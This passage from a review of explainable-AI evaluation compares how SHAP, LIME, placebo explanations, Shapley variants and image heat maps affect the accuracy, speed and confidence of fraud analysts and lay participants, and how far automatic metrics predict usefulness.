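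Analyst B makes more mistakes but loses less money, because a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a declined honest sale. At these costs, an analyst should decline a transaction once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%. An analyst trying to maximize accuracy would follow a different policy. Someone who approved all 100 transactions would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition of the second trial, but would have a regret of 13.2%.

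The parameters are rough estimates, and the analysts said in interviews that managers change their priorities with the season and the client. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other values, including setting the cost of a missed fraud at one to six times the transaction value. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between the conditions.

### Results of the second trial

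The reported decision times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated transaction, to represent the senior colleague's work. The last column below shows the times without this penalty.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Mean time | Time without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51 s | 38 s |
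| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67 s | 48 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 66 s | 49 s |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 58 s | 42 s |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56 s | 49 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62 s | 53 s |

The score alone raised accuracy by almost 6 points and saved 28 seconds per transaction, and both differences were significant. It barely changed the regret, because the analysts caught about the same share of frauds as before and improved mainly by declining fewer legitimate sales. Most of the time saved came from escalating fewer transactions.

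Adding explanations did not significantly change regret, accuracy or the escalation rate, but it slowed the analysts by 16 seconds with TreeSHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the overall result worse, since the shop also cares about speed.

LIME's regret looks noticeably worse than the others', possibly because its transactions were harder. The researchers assigned different transactions to each condition, and a few expensive frauds can greatly affect a measure based on money. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data and calculated what the regret would have been if the fraud model had made the decisions itself.

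| Explanation method | Regret of the model alone | Regret of the analysts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 16.4% | 11.6% | 4.8 points |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 9.7% | 1.2 points |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 10.0% | 0.2 points |

Ranking the methods by how much the analysts improved on the model moves LIME from last place to first. The figures are too uncertain for either ranking to be reliable. But if a company rejected LIME because of its 11.6% regret, that regret might be due to the transactions LIME happened to receive.

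### How far the two trials disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the change in the fraud rate. The analysts approved most transactions in both trials, which produces many errors when half the transactions are fraudulent and far fewer when 15% are. One can remove this effect by taking the shares of frauds caught and honest sales declined in the first trial and calculating the accuracy they would give at a fraud rate of 15%.

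| What the analysts saw | First trial, as reported | First trial, adjusted to 15% fraud | Second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

After the adjustment, the two trials' data-only results almost match, and their results with explanations differ by less than 3 points. The adjusted figures show analysts doing better with explanations than with only the data in both trials, while the original figures for the first trial showed the opposite. The only large difference left is 10 points, between the results for the score alone.

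The first trial measured the analysts' performance with the score alone on just 200 transactions. Chance may therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of explanations, since an unusually poor first result would make later results look like improvements. The apparent benefit may also have other causes. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expected little fraud may have judged badly when half the cases were fraudulent, and the calculation assumes that their error rates would stay the same at a different fraud rate. The analysts also had more practice by the second trial and could escalate difficult cases.

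### Placebo explanations and confidence

A placebo explanation is a random or irrelevant explanation that researchers use to separate the effect of its content from the effect of seeing any explanation. The idea comes from social psychology, where experiments found that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason contains no information.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same happens with software. Thirty people, split into three groups, used a prototype that recommended food with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, although a study with about ten people per group can only suggest this.

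*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that if almost any explanation makes users more satisfied, comparing an explanation with none is too easy a test. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends comparing new explanations with both no explanation and a random one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that few studies do so. An earlier study by the same team compared real and placebo explanations of chess puzzles, and people who received the real ones did significantly better on tests. The content of an explanation can therefore matter, at least when it teaches something that people can use later.

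The second fraud trial had two kinds of placebo. One listed features picked at random from those the model used, so it could include a relevant one by chance. The other listed details unrelated to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the internet address. Both looked like the real explanations and appeared beside the same data and score.

The regret with random features was 9.0%, almost the same as with the score alone and slightly lower than with any real method. Reading either placebo also took about as long as reading a real explanation. TreeSHAP was slower than the random features because the analysts escalated more often with it, about 16 times compared with 6. Without the escalation penalty, the two took almost equal time. Amarasinghe and colleagues had suggested a different reason, that the analysts saw TreeSHAP first and later learned to ignore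 unhelpful explanations.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the errors with placebos as similar to those in the other conditions, but the analysts caught only 29.9% of frauds with irrelevant features (about 23 out of 77), compared with 49.3% with the score alone (about 37 out of 75). In a simple test, a gap this large has roughly a 2% probability of arising by chance. It could still be a coincidence, because it is the most extreme of many possible comparisons, but it is also possible that irrelevant explanations do harm.

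The real explanations made the analysts more confident but did not improve their decisions. After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and said whether they had enough information.

| What the analysts saw | Sure of the decision (5 out of 5) | Enough information (4 or 5 out of 5) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 43% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 24% | 54% | 8.9% |
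| Score and TreeSHAP | 27% | 64% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 36% | 68% | 11.6% |

LIME had the highest ratings on both questions and the highest regret. A team that chose a method by asking the analysts would have chosen LIME in this trial, although the same analysts had rated it worst for speed in the first trial.

With the placebos, however, confidence stayed close to its level with the score alone. The analysts also rated the information worse than when they had only the data, even though they still had all the data. They could evidently tell that the placebos were poor. This differs from the food study, probably because a fraud analyst knows that the seconds in a timestamp don't help detect fraud.

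A test with language models in place of people gave a result closer to the food study's. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked two language models to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with or without written explanations based on SHAP. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In a placebo test, explanations that did not match the forecast raised the models' stated confidence about as much as real ones. That result may not apply to people, and the fraud analysts rated placebos lower, which is a reason to doubt that it applies to experts.

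### What the second trial could have missed

A result without a significant difference can mean that the explanations had no effect or that the trial was too small to detect it. The probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two conditions with n transactions each and an accuracy of about p, the smallest difference that a test detects with 80% power is approximately:

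Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. With p = 0.82 and n = 500, Δ is 0.068, or about 7 percentage points. Amarasinghe and colleagues used a looser threshold of 10%, which lowers Δ to about 6 points. They reported power only for decision time, where it was almost 70% for the comparison between explanations and the score alone.

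The trial was much less sensitive to missed frauds, which are the most expensive errors. With a fraud rate of 15%, each condition had only about 75 frauds. By the same formula, the smallest detectable difference in the share of frauds caught was about 23 points, or 20 with the looser threshold. That share fell by 9 to 11 points when the analysts saw real explanations. If the fall was not due to chance, it would mean about 1.5 more missed frauds per 100 transactions and raise the regret by more than 1 point. The trial had little chance of confirming a rise or fall of this size.

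Restoring the true fraud rate made the task more realistic but left fewer frauds in the sample. The first trial had about twice as many frauds in 300 transactions as the second had in 500. Researchers could keep the realistic rate and collect more decisions. For example, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from professional analysts.

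The uncertainty in the regret is also large. Martin and colleagues give 90% confidence intervals of 6.8% to 11.2% for the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% for TreeSHAP. If the two conditions are independent, TreeSHAP could have reduced the regret by up to about 2 points or increased it by up to about 3. The trial is therefore good evidence that TreeSHAP did not halve the regret, but it can't exclude a reduction of a fifth.

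A reduction of that size would be worth far more than the extra time. In the example with $100 transactions, one point of regret equals $3.40 per transaction, while 16 seconds of an analyst's time costs about 13 cents at $30 an hour. Even if only a tenth of the revenue were profit, a half-point reduction in regret would cover the cost of the delay. The conclusion that the explanations made the result worse therefore holds only if they had no effect on regret, which the trial was too small to establish. A shop with a long queue of orders might still value the time more highly.

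All three analysts began with only the data, then saw the score, and then used each explanation method in turn, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Effects of practice, fatigue or changing habits could therefore be mistaken for effects of the explanations, and a larger sample with the same order would not solve this problem. The approval rate rose from 80.8% with the score alone to between 85% and 86% with the placebos, which may explain why the analysts caught fewer frauds towards the end.

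Researchers can reduce this problem by changing the order for different participants. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students classify security alerts with four types of explanation, and rotated the order so that no type always came first. This order was fairer than the fraud study's, but each person judged only 16 alerts, far fewer than each fraud analyst reviewed. Three analysts are too few for a full rotation, but the fraud team could have mixed the explanation methods within each session.

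The results also might not apply to another team, because the 1,500 decisions with real explanations came from only three analysts. They were the only analysts available for this work, so the trial did cover the whole team that would have used the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues also checked that the differences in decision time remained after they controlled for differences between the analysts.

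In the interviews, the three analysts described using the explanations differently, so an average of their results may not describe any of them well. One used the explanations to find parts of the data worth checking, but paid attention to them only if they consistently matched past experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked faster as a result. The third read and checked each explanation, and expected to become faster after learning to trust them.

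The third analyst's expectation also suggests an effect that the trial could not measure. In their normal work, the analysts regularly learned which decisions had been wrong, but they received no such feedback during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was reliable. They asked for explanations that showed how accurate similar ones had been in the past, and for a screen that used the explanation to gather the important data in one place.

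## Eight Shapley formulas scored by metrics and by analysts

In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, published a study that compares metrics with people's judgements more directly than the fraud trials could. It tested eight versions of the Shapley calculation behind SHAP that differ in a single definition, whereas the three algorithms in the trials differed in several ways at once. The researchers scored all eight versions with standard metrics and in case reviews by people. The versions with the best metric scores included the ones people found most confusing, and none of the eight reliably made people's decisions more accurate.

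### What it means for a feature to be absent

Lloyd Shapley introduced his formula in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. For a model with d features, it gives feature i the contribution:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that output when feature i is also revealed. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

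The Shapley formula is the only one that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a member who contributes nothing gets nothing. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, pointed out that this uniqueness holds only after someone has chosen v. A fraud model can't run on a transaction with missing features, so the researcher has to replace them with something.

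Suppose a fraud model gives a score of 0.80 when the countries of the card and the internet connection differ, and 0 when they match. It does not use the delivery address. The countries differ in 10% of all transactions, but in 50% of those with a new delivery address. We want to explain the score of a transaction that has both a country mismatch and a new delivery address.

| What replaces an absent feature | Expected score with nothing known | Credit to mismatch | Credit to new address |
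|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, meaning no mismatch | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Either value, equally often | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The value in a random transaction | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0 |
| The value in a random transaction that shares the known features | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

With the replacement in the last row, the expected score rises from 0.08 to 0.40 when the new address is revealed first, because half of transactions with a new address have a mismatch. The score doesn't change when the address is revealed second. The address therefore gets a credit of 0.16, the average of 0.32 and 0, even though it is not an input to the model.

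This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten available features. The calculation in the last row, known as the conditional version, still gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor checking that a model ignores a sensitive feature could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

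Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the same behaviour can be useful. A model that excludes a sensitive feature may still depend on it indirectly through correlated ones, and the conditional version can reveal this. They argue that the right version depends on the application. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model used, which favours the marginal version in the third row. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares more about the data than about any particular model.

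Their experiments support both halves of the argument, though not equally well. In gene data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional version recovered more of the 40 than the marginal version did. In the loan data, they replaced each applicant's top-ranked features with average values, one at a time, and the marginal version lowered the predicted risk of default faster. That result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is replaced with its average.

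Each version also has a technical drawback. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that the conditional version needs an additional model of how the features are related, while the marginal version runs the model on combinations of values unlike those in its training data. The two agree only when the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. Users may not know which version they have. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it in practice with the marginal one.

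Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested these eight variants:

| Variant | What replaces an absent feature | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | Zero may not be a neutral value |
| Mean baseline | The feature's average | The average case may not exist |
| Uniform | Any value in a range, all equally likely | Ignores how common each value is |
| Marginal | Values taken together from one random past case | Can create impossible combinations |
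| Joint-Marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | Creates even more impossible combinations |
| Conditional | Values from past cases that resemble this one in the known features | Can credit features the model ignores |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case that gets a different result | Depends on how the search alters the case |
| Filtered Conditional | Values from past cases with scores in a chosen range | Depends on the range |

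### One method of estimation and one screen

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of v for every possible set of features. The study's fraud data had 54 features, which form about 18 quadrillion sets. Software packages therefore estimate Shapley values with various shortcuts, so when two packages give different results, the difference may come from their definitions or from estimation error. To avoid this ambiguity, the Feedzai team trained neural networks to produce the attributions directly, using the same design and training procedure for every variant.

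The team checked the networks against a slower estimate that used many more samples. The network picked the same top feature about 90% of the time for the zero baseline and Filtered Conditional, but 63% of the time for Conditional and 53% for Counterfactual. If these rates held for the cases people reviewed, participants with a Counterfactual explanation saw the wrong top feature almost half the time. The team attributes the differences between variants to their definitions, but for Conditional and Counterfactual, estimation error could also be responsible.

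For each case, participants saw the model's score and its percentile, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short reasons generated from the chart, such as "Age value of 70 is high". They could also look up the raw data. They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. Some cases had no explanation, as a control. As in the fraud trials, only the content of the explanation varied, but here the order was random.

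The cases came from five datasets, covering risks in pregnancy, two kinds of consumer credit, personal income and card fraud. For each dataset the team trained two models, a logistic regression and a large collection of decision trees. The 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call them all analysts, but only five were professional fraud analysts. Most of the others knew machine learning well, and 25 of the 37 were familiar with Shapley explanations. But on four of the five datasets, at most four participants claimed any knowledge of the subject.

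The team analysed the reviews with mixed-effects models, which are regressions that estimate an average effect for each variant while allowing for similarity between reviews by the same person or in the same dataset. The regressions also controlled for how uncertain the scoring model was, how far its score was from the truth, and how many cases the participant had already reviewed.

They report most effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 70% means odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7* explains that raising e to the power of a logistic regression coefficient gives the odds ratio. If people call an average explanation clear 70% of the time, a variant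 with an odds ratio of 1.52 has odds of 3.55, or a probability of 78%. With an odds ratio of 0.57, the probability would be 57%. For confidence, which has three levels, the ratio describes the odds of giving a higher rating.

### The two sets of scores

Besides deletion and insertion, the team measured three properties of the explanations. Sparsity shows how far an explanation concentrates on a few features:

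sparsity = (|φ₁| + … + |φ_d|) / √(φ₁² + … + φ_d²)

A lower value means a sparser explanation. In the example above, the marginal attribution of 0.72 and 0 scores 1, the minimum, while the conditional attribution of 0.56 and 0.16 scores 1.24.

Sensitivity is the change in the attributions after a small change to the input, divided by the change in the model's score. Low values are better, because an explanation should not change completely when the input barely changes. Contrastivity uses the same ratio but compares the input with an altered version on the other side of the model's decision threshold, and high values are better. The two measures are almost opposites, because a variant whose attributions change a lot for a given change in score will tend to do well on contrastivity and badly on sensitivity.

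In the table below, sparsity, sensitivity and contrastivity are average ranks from 1 (best) to 8. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Here both measure the model's uncertainty, rather than its output, as features are removed or restored. The last three columns are odds ratios. Bold type marks the best value on each metric and the clearest variant.

| Variant | Sparsity | Sensitivity | Contrastivity | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
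|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 3.97 | 4.10 | 4.40 | **0.11** | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | 4.39 | 5.21 | 4.65 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | 5.25 | **2.81** | 6.09 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 4.40 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Joint-Marginal | 4.98 | 3.51 | 5.38 | 0.16 | 0.75 | **1.52** | 1.20 | 1.19 |
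| Conditional | 5.68 | 4.73 | 3.92 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | 5.17 | 5.21 | 5.94 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered Conditional | **2.15** | 6.77 | **1.47** | 0.18 | **0.95** | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Filtered Conditional had the best sparsity, contrastivity and insertion scores, yet people rated it among the most confusing. The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity rating. People rated Joint-Marginal the clearest, although a team would have had no reason to choose it from its metric scores. Its lead over Marginal may be partly luck, because the two produce similar explanations and the difference between their clarity ratings is small enough to be due to chance.

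The odds ratios for confidence and accuracy compare each variant with the control, which had no explanation. Clarity could not be rated without an explanation, so its odds ratios compare each variant with the average explanation instead. A clarity ratio of 0.68 therefore means that a variant was rated less clear than average, not that it was worse than no explanation.

No variant changed accuracy by more than chance could explain, but the accuracy estimates are imprecise. If people in the control condition were right 75% of the time, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a variant that raised this to about 84%. Confidence rose most with Conditional, Counterfactual and the mean baseline. The two variants that raised it most were also the ones the networks estimated least accurately.

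### Whether the metrics predict usefulness

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the metrics are "decoupled" from both clarity and usefulness for decisions. The evidence on clarity is strong enough to rule out using metric scores to choose a readable explanation. Across the eight variants, the rank correlation between clarity and metric score is −0.67 for insertion, −0.60 for sparsity, −0.41 for deletion, −0.29 for contrastivity and 0.16 for low sensitivity, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only eight variants, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.74 to be statistically significant, so these figures don't establish that better metric scores make explanations less clear. But they give no sign of the positive relation a team would need to use the metrics as a guide.

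The team also used each explanation's metric scores to predict, for individual cases, whether the participant would find it clear and feel confident. None of the standard metrics was positively associated with either rating, and participants were less confident when the explanation was sparser.

The display may account for part of the result on sparsity. Researchers value sparse explanations because they leave less to read. But every participant saw four bars, whether the remaining features had large attributions or none, so sparse explanations saved no reading. They may even have looked worse, with one long bar and three tiny ones. The result could have been different if the test had shown only as many bars as each explanation needed.

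The zero baseline may also have done well on deletion for a technical reason. If the Feedzai team's metric replaced features with zero, Picard and colleagues' result for linear models implies that the metric favoured this baseline, however useful the explanation was to a reader. People saw explanations that compared each case with one where every feature was zero, such as a pregnant patient aged zero with no blood pressure.

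A faithful explanation can still be confusing, so a mismatch between faithfulness metrics and clarity is not by itself a fault in the metrics. The study offers little evidence on the more serious claim that the metrics fail to predict usefulness. Its case-level regressions predict clarity and confidence, but not accuracy. The average results for each variant do not settle the question either. The accuracy ratios range from 0.76 to 1.19, and judging from their published standard errors, a spread at least this wide would occur about one time in five even if all eight variants had the same effect. The study therefore produced no reliable ranking by accuracy to test the metrics against.

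Metric scores could still be related to accuracy on individual cases. An explanation with a good deletion score might help with one transaction while one with a poor score misleads on another, and the two effects could cancel out in a variant's average. Adding accuracy to the case-level regressions would test this.

Review time was the only objective measure on which the variants differed. The median review took 16% longer with the zero baseline than without an explanation, and 11% longer with Uniform. The effect for the zero baseline is more than three times its standard error. No variant made a reliable difference to the slowest reviews, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the effect on time as negligible. People also rated both the zero baseline and Uniform as confusing, so for these two variants the clarity ratings were consistent with the longer median times. For a fraud team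 with a long queue, the added time outweighs the zero baseline's favorable deletion score.

The analysis also estimates one effect per variant across all five datasets and all participants, so a variant could have helped professional analysts with fraud cases and hindered machine-learning specialists with medical ones without changing the average. The five professionals reviewed cases about 12% faster than the others but were no more accurate.

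### Confidence and automation bias

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a sign of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition from earlier research that distinguishes two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors when they follow a system's wrong advice.

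Both are errors in what people do, and confidence ratings don't record them. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal them either. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and wrong in 20, and people must choose between two answers:

| Condition | Follow the model when it is right | Follow the model when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 78 |
| Explanation A | 75 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 78 |
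| Explanation B | 67 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 78 |

Explanation A makes people follow more wrong advice and explanation B makes them follow less of it, but accuracy is the same in all three conditions. People could feel more confident with either explanation. The Feedzai results fit both patterns and a third, in which explanations changed how people felt about their decisions without changing the decisions.

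Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured automation bias directly in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a model's estimate. About 7% of the time, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

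A study by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, which probably increased the effect.

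Neither study isolates the effect of an explanation. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* comes closer, because its feedback on X-ray images included heat maps. Once participants had received all the feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). But these figures reflect the combined effect of the heat maps and the AI's yes-or-no decision.

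In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then with a model's answer, then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the answer and 48.8% with the explanation added. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81, so explanations raised confidence but not accuracy, as in the Feedzai study. The effect of explanations did not differ significantly when the model was wrong, though with 27 participants the experiment could have missed a difference. Confidence can therefore rise without a gain in accuracy or a detectable increase in reliance on wrong answers.

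Their experiment with questions from a law school admission test was more encouraging. Each participant saw ten questions, and the model was wrong on four. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer rejected it and found the right one 27.5% of the time. With explanations written by a language model, that rose to 47.5%. People also agreed with correct answers more often, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These explanations also had the highest average trust ratings, so a team that treated high trust as a warning sign would have rejected the most useful form of help.

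A simpler measure is how often people agree with the model. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) uses it in a study of parole decisions, where agreement was 58.9% without explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference well within the range expected by chance. This measure can't separate justified reliance from automation bias, because it counts agreement with correct and incorrect advice together.

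One result in the Feedzai study is consistent with automation bias. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth, with an odds ratio of 0.19. They may have been following the score, or the cases that misled the model may have misled people too. The odds ratio is an average over all conditions, including the control, so it does not show that explanations made the problem worse. Testing that would require comparing how often people followed a wrong score with and without an explanation.

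Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have published the 3,735 reviews, so other researchers could attempt this comparison. There may be too few reviews for a firm answer about any single variant. If they were spread equally over the nine conditions and the model was wrong in a fifth of them, each condition would contain about 83 wrong scores, enough to detect a difference of about 22 percentage points in how often people followed those scores.

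## Heat maps for image classifiers

Researchers who test explanations on photographs can recruit far more people than the fraud teams could, because almost anyone can judge whether a picture shows a fox. Four studies from 2021 and 2022 scored the same image explanations with both people and automatic metrics, and none found that a standard metric reliably predicted which explanations would help. Later work has repeated the comparison, and one team has trained a model to predict how people will rate an explanation.

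### How a heat map marks pixels

An image classifier turns pixel colour values into a score for each class, such as "red fox". A heat map, also called an attribution map or saliency map, is a feature attribution for one class score. It gives each pixel a number, shown as a colour over the photograph. Methods differ in how they calculate the numbers.

| Method | How it scores a pixel |
|---|---|
| Saliency | How much the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly (the gradient) |
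| Gradient × Input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a blank image to the photograph |
| SmoothGrad | Saliency averaged over many copies of the photograph with random noise |
| Occlusion | How far the class score falls when a patch covers the pixel |
| Grad-CAM | How strongly the last convolutional layer detects patterns there that raise the class score |

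Most of the studies below include Grad-CAM. A network such as ResNet50 reduces a photograph to a grid of 7 × 7 cells, with a number in each cell for the strength of each learned pattern. For every cell, Grad-CAM calculates:

value = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Aₖ is the strength of pattern k in the cell, and αₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that pattern. Suppose a cell contains a pointed ear with strength 2 and grass with strength 3, and their weights αₖ for "red fox" are 0.5 and −0.2. The cell's value is 1.0 − 0.6, or 0.4. Grad-CAM then stretches the grid over the photograph. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a standard input image, so Grad-CAM can mark a fox's head but not the outline of its ear.

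### Heat maps or similar photographs

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to check the labels that the network ResNet-34 gave to photographs. About half worked with photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 classes of animals and objects, and the rest with photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Each person saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right.

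One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw a heat map, one group from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest class score. Another group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were most similar to the input, based on the network's internal features. The last group saw a map from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier, so the map served much like a placebo.

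Each dataset had 450 test images. The classifier had labelled 150 correctly and 150 incorrectly. The other 150 were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. In the table, the first two columns of results cover all the images, and the last two cover only the unaltered dog photographs.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet accuracy | Dog accuracy | Correct dog labels accepted | Wrong dog labels rejected |
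|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, people did best with similar photographs, and their performance did not differ significantly between the three kinds of heat map. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heat maps often mark the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Similar photographs can expose an error. For example, when the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the photographs showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

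For dog images, showing people similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation heat maps made them significantly less accurate than showing them the confidence score alone. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group did.

The ranking for dogs depends on this unusual mix of images. If the classifier is right in a share p of cases, people's accuracy is:

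accuracy = p × (correct labels accepted) + (1 − p) × (wrong labels rejected)

With the rates in the table, people do better with similar photographs than with the confidence score alone once p exceeds about 66%. ResNet-34 was right on about 77% of ordinary dog photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results to match the ordinary mix, people with similar photographs scored highest, at 82.9%. The photographs made people accept more labels, which helps when most labels are right.

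The reweighted results also allow a comparison with the classifier working alone, which accepted its own label whenever its confidence passed the best threshold. On dogs, the classifier scored 81.1%, and people did worse with the confidence score or any heat map. On ImageNet, the classifier scored 80.8%, people with the confidence score 84.8%, and people with heat maps up to 88.8%. About half of the largest improvement therefore came from adding a person. Even people with the placebo map beat the classifier by around 6 points, so beating the classifier is not evidence that a map explained anything about it.

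Nguyen and colleagues then correlated people's accuracy on each image with three automatic scores, including the Pointing Game. All three measure how well the map matches a box someone drew around the object. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case.

These figures probably understate the true correlation. Only about two people saw each image with each explanation, so the accuracy for a single image is very noisy. If half of the variation between images were noise, a true correlation of 0.31 would appear as 0.22. The comparison also covered only correctly labelled photographs, so it can't show whether a well-placed map helps people catch errors. Because the scores measure agreement with a drawn box, the result provides no evidence about faithfulness metrics.

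In a smaller test, 11 machine-learning researchers answered correctly 76.7% of the time with similar photographs (138 of 180) and 68.0% of the time with Grad-CAM (102 of 150). By a simple statistical test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

### Learning to predict the classifier

People in that experiment could see the explanation while they decided. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, instead tested whether people had learned something from explanations that they could apply to new images without one. Participants studied examples, each with the classifier's prediction and a heat map, and then predicted the classifier's output for new photographs. The score for this is Utility-K:

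Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

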